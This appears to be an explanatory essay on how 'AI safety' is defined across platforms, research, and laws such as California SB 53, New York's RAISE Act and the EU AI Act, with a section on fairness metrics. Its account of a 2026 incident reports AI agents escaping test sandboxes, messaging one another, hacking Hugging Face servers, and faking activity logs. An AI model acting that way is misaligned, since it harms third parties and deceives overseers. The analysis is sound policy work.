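# What "Trust and Safety" Means for AI in Different Political Systems: Catastrophic Risk, Fairness, Accountability and State Information Control

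## How "trust and safety" and "AI safety" came to mean several things

"Trust and safety", "AI safety" and "trustworthy AI" are names for efforts to keep computer systems, and artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, from harming people. Online marketplaces began to use "trust and safety" around 1999 for their work against fraud. "AI safety" developed among researchers who worried, from the mid-2000s on, about what very capable machines might do. The European Union's advisers and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, brought "trustworthy AI" into policy in 2019. Governments, companies and scholars now apply all three terms to the same products but disagree about which harms they cover. *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), published by the London policy institute Chatham House, found no global consensus on what AI safety is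 and traced the differences between national definitions to political values.

### Platform work against fraud and abuse

The auction site eBay was among the first companies to use the name "trust and safety" prominently. In 1999 it announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which included customer support and a simple way to use escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. In 2002 it put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a new "Rules, Trust and Safety" team to spot fraud before money changed hands. Cryst, Grossman and colleagues write in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* that "trust" at eBay meant confidence among users and between them and the company, and "safety" meant keeping those users safe.

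The phrase also helped settle an argument inside the company. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted a community that governed itself, with users watching one another. Meg Whitman, the chief executive who led its expansion, wanted a centrally regulated "well-lit marketplace". Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, argues from company documents that "Trust and Safety" joined the two visions by presenting the company's surveillance of its users as protection, which made central control sound compatible with community. Other large platforms then adopted the practice. *‘Trust and safety’*, a peer-reviewed study of platform capitalism, gives a less suspicious account, in which firms had to develop their own protection because the internet crosses borders and has no dominant security provider. Both accounts can be true, and both describe private companies doing work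 that people elsewhere expect of the police.

According to TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a primer by the field's professional association, early teams dealt with fraud, scams, phishing, spam and malware. From the mid-2000s, social media widened the job to include writing rules on what users could post and building tools to enforce them. Cryst and colleagues list child exploitation, suicide and self-harm, incitement and terrorism, hate speech and disinformation among the field's priorities. By their definition, the abuse often involves "using products the way they are designed to work". A messaging app that delivers a threat to someone's family, for example, is working as designed. AI companies have since extended the name to chatbots and image generators, where the product may produce the threat as well as deliver it.

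### Systems that do not do what their makers intend

The research field of AI safety began with a concern about unintended harm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's) as a threat to human existence. Effective altruism, a movement that gives moral priority to reducing such threats, has strongly influenced the field since.

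Dario Amodei and colleagues brought the subject closer to existing machines in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about "accidents", harmful behaviour that no one intended and that comes from poor design, and they set out five problems for engineers:

- negative side effects, where a system damages something on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, where it finds a way to score well without doing the task;
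- scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system when people cannot check everything it does;
- safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial without trying something disastrous;
- distributional shift, where it meets conditions unlike those of its training.

The term "AI safety" has since widened beyond accidents. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, written by a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, counts stopping people from using AI "for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. *Breaking Down AI Safety* (Hung, 2025) finds that the term now covers existential risk, bias, inequality, privacy and accountability, and that people at international meetings raise these under one heading without engaging with each other's concerns.

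*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would agree with this. In practice, though, many of the same researchers reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal. That work has its own community, known as FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency). Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundary of a field matters because it affects which research its members take seriously and which experts politicians consult. They say less about a problem with their own definition, which is that two governments can both endorse AI safety without agreeing on any particular harm to prevent.

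### "Trustworthy AI" as a policy term

In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). Commerce was a consideration from the start. In its December 2018 draft, the group used the phrase "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" and expected an ethical approach to win users' trust and so speed the uptake of AI. The draft drew more than 500 comments.

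The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, on 8 April 2019. It defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Safety, the whole subject of the research field described above, shares one of these requirements with technical robustness. In 2020 the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers.

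In May 2019, a few weeks after the guidelines, ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency; "robustness, security and safety"; and accountability. That June, the leaders of the G20, including China's, welcomed principles drawn from it. The OECD's 2024 revision added language on misinformation and on people's ability to override, repair or shut down a system that shows undesired behaviour. The second addition is close to what safety researchers had been asking for.

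Such lists are easier to endorse than to apply. *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) reviews about 100 sets of AI guidelines and finds no principle that all of them tied to trustworthiness. Many tied it to nearly everything their writers thought good. The guidelines rarely explained how to handle conflicts between those things, such as between transparency and privacy. Reinhardt concludes that "trustworthy" risks becoming a buzzword, which seems right for the guidelines of that period. The word means more when someone attaches a standard to it and specifies who checks that the standard is met.

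### Trust is not trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a quality of the thing or institution that the person relies on. Either can exist without the other. A patient might trust a chatbot's fluent answer about a symptom and follow it, even though gaps in the training data made the answer wrong. Conversely, doctors might ignore a diagnostic tool that passes every test.

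Reinhardt points out that people need trust only when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose, and that no one can create it alone, because the person relying on the system has to grant it. Most of the guidelines treated trust as something to build, usually because people would not otherwise adopt AI, and few warned against blind trust. In the preamble to its Recommendation, the OECD calls trust "a key enabler of digital transformation" and trustworthiness a key factor in the adoption of AI. A government or company that mainly wants adoption has a reason to raise trust whether or not the systems have earned it, so it matters whether a programme for "trusted AI" measures trust or trustworthiness.

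### Safety and security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies to AI the distinction English speakers make between aviation safety, which covers dangers such as faulty engines, and airport security, which covers threats such as bombs. It separates the two by intent, defining safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operation. By these definitions, a self-driving car that handles ordinary traffic well but can be taken over remotely by a hacker is safe but not secure.

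The two call for different tools, as Lin and colleagues illustrate with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, lets the recipient notice an accidental error. It doesn't protect against a forger, who can change the text and compute a new checksum to match. That requires a code that depends on a secret key. The categories still overlap, because a hacker who takes control of a car may cause a crash.

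Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reports that specialists agree on the technical meaning of AI security, which is protecting models from hacks, data theft and poisoned training data, but disagree about what AI safety includes. Politicians often use "security" to mean protecting a state from threats that AI enables, as the British government did when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

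A test of intent also leaves some cases that fit neither of the engineers' two terms well. A person who has a chatbot write a threatening letter means harm but doesn't have to attack the system to get the letter. A model that gives a true answer to a question its government wants unanswered has neither malfunctioned nor been attacked. Platform moderators would recognise the threatening letter as their business, and a censor would recognise the forbidden answer.

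### One word for both

Many languages use one word for both safety and security, including German (*Sicherheit*) and Spanish (*seguridad*). *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes English as one of the few languages that separate them. The most consequential example for AI is the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which also covers both.

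Translators differ on whether to render the Chinese word *anquan* as "safety" or "security". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, was issued with an English title that includes "basic security requirements". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, used "basic safety requirements" in the title of its translation, reasoning that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than sabotage. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, writes "safety/security" where the context does not settle the meaning. He notes that *anquan* can refer to extreme risks from AI, to the cybersecurity of models, or to "content security for sensitive political topics".

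Context often determines what *anquan* means. For years senior leaders of the Chinese Communist Party called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan reads this as a concern with national security and with China's sovereign control over the technology. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan* in a passage that also dealt with food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief. Sheehan takes the word there to refer to large-scale threats to public safety. The compound *guojia anquan* (国家安全) means national or state security. Decoding China's *Security*, a dictionary entry by Hellström, argues that the state uses this term chiefly for protecting the party's own rule. *Anquan* does not always carry that political meaning, since Chinese food inspectors also use the word.

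### The parties and the questions

Six groups appear throughout the debate. AI companies build the models and make the first decision about what a model will refuse to do. Safety researchers study how advanced systems go wrong and how people can keep control of them. Fairness scholars study how automated systems treat different groups of people. Platform moderators write and enforce the rules on what users may post or generate. Regulators make and apply binding rules. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, as both the country's primary online censorship office and the body that reviews generative AI products before public release. Safety institutes are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced models. Britain and the United States founded the first ones in late 2023.

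When one of these groups calls a system safe, five questions bring out what it means:

- Whom or what does this kind of safety protect? It may be everyone alive, a minority group, a customer or a government.
- From what? A machine out of control is a different danger from a biased one or a disobedient one.
- Who decides what is safe enough?
- By what instrument: a law, a technical standard, a test before release, a lawsuit, a company's own rules?
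- What counts as failure?

For eBay in 2002, the answers were simple. The company protected buyers and sellers from fraud, made the decisions itself, and enforced its own rules with a team of investigators. It failed when a buyer's money was gone before anyone noticed. For AI, the answers vary much more, and safety has four main meanings. Some people mean preventing catastrophe: mass death, vast damage, or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Others mean fairness, so that automated systems do not treat a group of people worse without justification. Others mean accountability, a duty on those who build or use AI to explain their conduct to a body that can impose consequences. A state may also mean control of information, in which case a safe model keeps forbidden content out of its answers.

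Governments use the same terms to make two further claims. The first is that safe AI is AI that does not weaken the nation against its rivals. The second is that shutting people out of the technology also harms them. Countries without leading AI companies press this second claim most strongly.

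## Safety as the prevention of catastrophe

People who use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe distinguish catastrophes from other harms by their scale, their irreversibility (as with extinction) and their cause. A model might carry out a major cyberattack or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or people might lose control of it and be unable to correct or stop it when it acts against their intentions. A biased hiring tool can damage thousands of careers and still fall outside this sense of the word, which is one reason safety researchers and fairness scholars disagree.

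### What the laws count as catastrophic

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turned the idea into a legal definition. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. The first is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The second is more than $1 billion in property damage. Either must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

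- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. To qualify, harm must be large enough and have one of the specified causes. If a hospital let such a model calculate drug doses and an ordinary error killed 200 patients, the deaths would pass the threshold. But the case would probably fall outside the definition, because the model had not helped anyone make a weapon, carried out an attack or escaped human control. Although arguments about catastrophe often emphasize irreversibility,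 the definition does not require it, and a billion dollars' worth of property damage can count even if the owner can rebuild.

Legislators could have chosen a different threshold. An earlier California Assembly analysis of the same bill put it at more than 100 people. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) also originally set it at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York later amended the act, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now use the same definition.

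The wording may differ in one respect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, a model that evades control counts only if it does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Read literally, this condition is circular because it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but it suggests that New York wanted to exclude trivial escapes.

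The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. The term means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on a model. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, narrows this to four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The California statute does not cover harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour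 on a large scale.

The Code also covers how companies organise themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four jobs (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
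|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Scale | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | No figure; significant effect on the EU market, able to spread at scale |
| Causes | Weapons assistance; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | The same three, with a qualification on evading control | Open-ended; the Code names weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation |
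| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |

The computing thresholds are a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure in advance. The European threshold is ten times lower than the American one, so it covers more models. In California and New York, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the same figure for New York. A California developer with less revenue still has some obligations if its model passes the computing threshold, including publishing a basic report on each new model.

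Federal law has not displaced the state acts. The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in September 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a House draft from a Republican and a Democrat would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The Senate draft would therefore replace state disclosure rules with a stronger power than either state has given itself.

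### How companies turn the idea into release decisions

SB 53 leaves most of the detail to the companies. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. Usually, the company picks a danger, describes a capability that would make the danger realistic, tests each new model for that capability, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if it has the capability.

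The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, far above California's figures. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could open up new routes, and the safeguards must then cover development as well.

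OpenAI applied the upper threshold in August 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company judged an upcoming model, Astra, to have reached the critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that it might carry out sophisticated attacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. A rule that covered only release would not have applied at that stage, because OpenAI had not released the model.

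Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is modelled on biosafety laboratories, where more dangerous organisms require stricter containment. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its third level of protection, with tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and filters against questions about weapons. Anthropic did this because it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make such a weapon, although it had not shown that the model could. This approach puts the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its earlier promise to halt training whenever its safeguards fell short.

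The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework, so a company can reduce its legal duties by editing that framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

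Even when a framework has not changed, people can disagree about what it requires. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex at the "High" level for cybersecurity without the protections against deception and sabotage that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported the complaint as a possible breach of SB 53. OpenAI replied that those protections were necessary only for models that combined strong cyber skills with an ability to work independently for long periods.

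### How strong the evidence is for each risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the survey led by Yoshua Bengio, presents stronger evidence for some of the main risks than for others. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, although it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the end.

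On biological and chemical weapons, the report finds that models can supply detailed laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices make such weapons. A model can answer a virology question well without enabling its user to grow a virus, because practical obstacles remain, such as getting materials and doing the laboratory work. It is hard to judge how much protection these obstacles still give.

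Loss of control has the weakest support in the report. The report judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and it noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. It also noted that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so tests might miss a dangerous capability before release.

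Bengio's group published these judgements in February 2026. Five months later, OpenAI's models supplied evidence of a kind that the report had not had.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer) a piece of software to break into and a hidden answer to retrieve. The agents worked with reduced safeguards inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks exploited flaws in an internal service for installing software and reached the internet through it. They also used the service to leave messages sharing their discoveries with each other.

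Some of the agents then looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used previously unknown software flaws and login credentials exposed online to run code on dozens of the company's servers. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, which drew on an independent investigation by the research group METR. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Many already had the correct answer but kept going because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had obtained it.

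The damage was limited. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some source code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with any software it shipped. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control, both of which are causes named in California's definition of catastrophic risk. But no one died, and none of the published accounts mentions losses anywhere near $1 billion, so the intrusion was too small to count as a catastrophe under the statute. It is still good evidence that the risk the statute describes is real.

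SB 53 also has a lower category, the "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED, this was because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

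But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The exception for tests applies to "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, yet the agents faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that the exception therefore didn't apply, and that the only open question was whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, as the clause requires. The state's emergency office took a different view, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The same argument would probably have arisen under New York's act had it been in force.

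European law comes closer to covering the case. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report a "serious incident". The definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and it sets no minimum number of victims. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable, and OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office.

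The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* raises a serious counterargument, that the duty begins only when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. That reasoning is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an internal prototype and whose agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about intrusions by their agents. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers still dispute whether the Act covers these intrusions.

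So the incident would not count as a catastrophe under any of these laws. It would probably count as serious under EU law, but California, applying its specialised AI law, treated it as neither catastrophic nor serious. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". California's attorney general sued the company in November under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

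"Loss of control" has two meanings in that dispute. The attorney general applies it to agents that temporarily escape their restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for cases in which people have no clear way to regain control, whereas in July they did regain it.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

The argument for prioritizing catastrophic risks begins with the claim that a very large harm should not be ignored just because it is unlikely. If an event would kill ten million people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss is 10,000 lives a year, which is more than many dangers that governments already regulate cause.

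Critics object that nobody knows the probability. If one expert puts it at one in a hundred and another at one in a million, the expected loss is either 100,000 lives a year or ten, and the calculation gives a policymaker no guidance. It can also justify almost anything, since a large enough imagined disaster outweighs every present harm. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047, an earlier and stricter state bill, were "hypothetical", and he later vetoed it.

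Defenders can reply that most of the rules they want don't depend on estimating the odds of a disaster. A company can test whether its model finds unknown software flaws without such an estimate, and use the result to decide which safeguards to add. This reply works better for cyberattacks, where testers can observe the skill directly, than for loss of control, where a model that detects a test may behave differently in use. Since July, though, it is no longer fair to call AI agents that escape confinement and attack a third party "hypothetical".

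Irreversibility is a separate reason to give catastrophic risks special treatment. Societies mostly learn to manage technology by making mistakes. After an aircraft crash, for example, investigators find the fault and regulators change the rules. That method fails if the first mistake leaves nobody able to correct it. This argument concerns society's ability to recover and learn, not the finality of death, which is the same for a victim of a small accident. It therefore supports special treatment only for the most extreme cases, such as a permanent loss of control. It gives weaker support to a threshold of 50 casualties, because governments have learned to investigate disasters of that size.

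The definitions may also miss harm that builds up slowly, because California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides or violent crimes among its users. Even if those claims are true and the victims eventually number in the hundreds, no single incident would pass the threshold. Defenders answer that a law needs a definite trigger and that other laws can deal with such harms. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, observes that most state AI laws and bills already focus on bias, discrimination or deception of consumers. This division is reasonable as long as those other laws exist and legislators do not treat a catastrophe law as having settled the question of safety. SB 53 also requires a yearly review of its definitions, but the review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not the number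 of victims or the single-incident rule.

Preventing catastrophe also requires acting early, because tests, audits and trained inspectors take years to set up. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, compares AI policy to national security, where "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do about it". Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and SB 53 requires neither.

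Legislators who act early must guess what the danger will look like. The legislators who wrote SB 53 expected reportable harm to come mainly with injuries or enormous damage, and the first big test of their law involved neither. Wiener's claim about SB 1047 is also impossible to check, and he is defending his own bill. But the outcome doesn't show that California acted too soon, because legislators could have relied on what safety researchers were already predicting and required companies to report escapes from testing, whatever the damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described the underlying behaviour, systems that score well without doing the task, ten years earlier.

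The remaining complaint is that OpenAI's competitors may be less able to afford compliance. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and use a lot of computing power. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned California against burdensome regulation and asked readers to imagine the Space Race with an aerospace industry held back by state rules. A year later, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, a technology executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, doubts that competitors can absorb such costs as easily as OpenAI can. If he is right, OpenAI could benefit from the stricter rule even if it sincerely wants it.

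The $500 million revenue threshold addresses much of this complaint by exempting smaller firms from the most expensive duties. It also leaves a gap, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer earns less than that. Newsom made a similar argument against SB 1047, saying that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53, which he did sign, acknowledges in its opening findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

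## Safety as fairness and protection from discrimination

Fairness scholars are usually concerned with harm from many small decisions, such as refusing a loan or discarding a job application, rather than the single enormous event that laws against catastrophe address. The person affected may never learn that software played a part. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system treats a group worse without justification, whether or not anyone intends it. A lender's model that has no data on applicants' race can still use their postcodes, which in many cities predict race well. A hiring model trained on a company's past choices can learn any prejudices that shaped them.

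Most disputes are about what counts as "unjustified". Groups often differ in what a system tries to predict, so unequal results alone don't prove discrimination. Statisticians have proposed several tests to separate fair differences from unfair ones.

### Three tests that conflict

For a bank that uses software to flag risky borrowers, the three most common tests are:

- **Equal selection rates:** the bank approves the same share of each group.
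- **Equal error rates:** the software wrongly flags the same share of each group's reliable borrowers, and misses the same share of each group's defaulters.
- **Equal precision:** a warning is right equally often, whichever group the applicant belongs to.

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In group A, 50 will default, and in group B, 20 will. In each group, the software flags 80% of the people who will default, and 80% of the people it flags will default. In group A it flags 50 people, 40 of whom will default. The other 10 are reliable borrowers, so the software wrongly flags 20% of the group's 50 reliable borrowers. In group B it flags 20 people, 16 of whom will default. The other four are 5% of the group's 80 reliable borrowers.

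A reliable borrower in group A is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly refused as one in group B, although a warning means the same thing in both groups. The bank could remove this gap by flagging more people in group B, as the last column shows.

| | Group A | Group B, equal precision | Group B, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters / reliable borrowers | 50 / 50 | 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 |
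| Warnings | 50 | 20 | 32 |
| Correct warnings | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Reliable borrowers wrongly flagged | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) | 16 (20%) |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Applicants approved | 50 | 80 | 68 |

Now half the warnings about group B are wrong. The change harms another 12 reliable borrowers in that group and helps nobody in group A. Requiring equal selection rates also causes errors. If the bank flags 35 people in each group, it must flag at least 15 reliable borrowers in group B and lend to at least 15 people in group A who will default, even if its software predicts every default correctly.

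Better engineering short of perfect prediction can't remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the criteria cannot all hold when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. If *p* is the share of a group that defaults, then:

false-alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of defaulters caught

When the last two terms are equal for both groups, the false-alarm rate must rise with *p*. In the example, it is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B.

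*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The scores must be calibrated, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 default. Reliable borrowers must also get the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and defaulters must get the same average score, *y*. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of defaulters. In the example, this gives 50*x* + 50*y* = 50 for group A and 80*x* + 20*y* = 20 for group B. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. In general, the conditions can all hold only if the software never errs or the groups default at the same rate.

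Both papers came out of a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because ProPublica was measuring error rates, while Northpointe was measuring precision, the share of defendants rated higher risk who did reoffend.

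Someone therefore has to decide whose mistakes matter most, and mathematics doesn't settle that. The records are also open to dispute. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more arrests for the same conduct, and a model that predicts arrests with equal precision across groups will reproduce the difference.

### Bias in recent language models

Researchers can avoid part of this conflict by changing only the applicant's apparent group and seeing whether the model's answer changes. This method requires no assumption about how often each group defaults or reoffends. Karvonen and Marks (2025) used it to study hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash CVs that differed in the race and sex they suggested. In simple tests, telling the models not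 to discriminate prevented bias. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

In October 2025, MIT Technology Review tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for caste bias. It gave the model 105 English sentences, each with a gap to fill with either "Dalit", the name for people at the bottom of the caste order, or "Brahmin", the caste at the top. GPT-5 chose the stereotypical word in 80 of them, or 76%. It almost never refused to complete a sentence, whereas the older GPT-4o had refused 42% of them.

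Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures may not describe today's products. The two studies also measured different things. A model that completes a sentence with a stereotype might still judge Dalit applicants fairly, and a model that passes a simple hiring test might still treat applicants unfairly in a real recruitment system. A company that reports "no bias" tells the public little unless it names the group, the task and the measure.

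### Europe: discrimination as a breach of fundamental rights

The EU AI Act puts its main protections against discrimination in its rules for "high-risk" systems. According to National Law Review (2026), these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The provider must examine its data for biases likely to damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must try to correct them. Before selling the system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets these and other requirements.

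The Act doesn't specify which statistical test a system must pass. It relies on older equality law, under which a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The bank in the example would have to argue that its software met that standard, and a court could reasonably consider any of the three measures.

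These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

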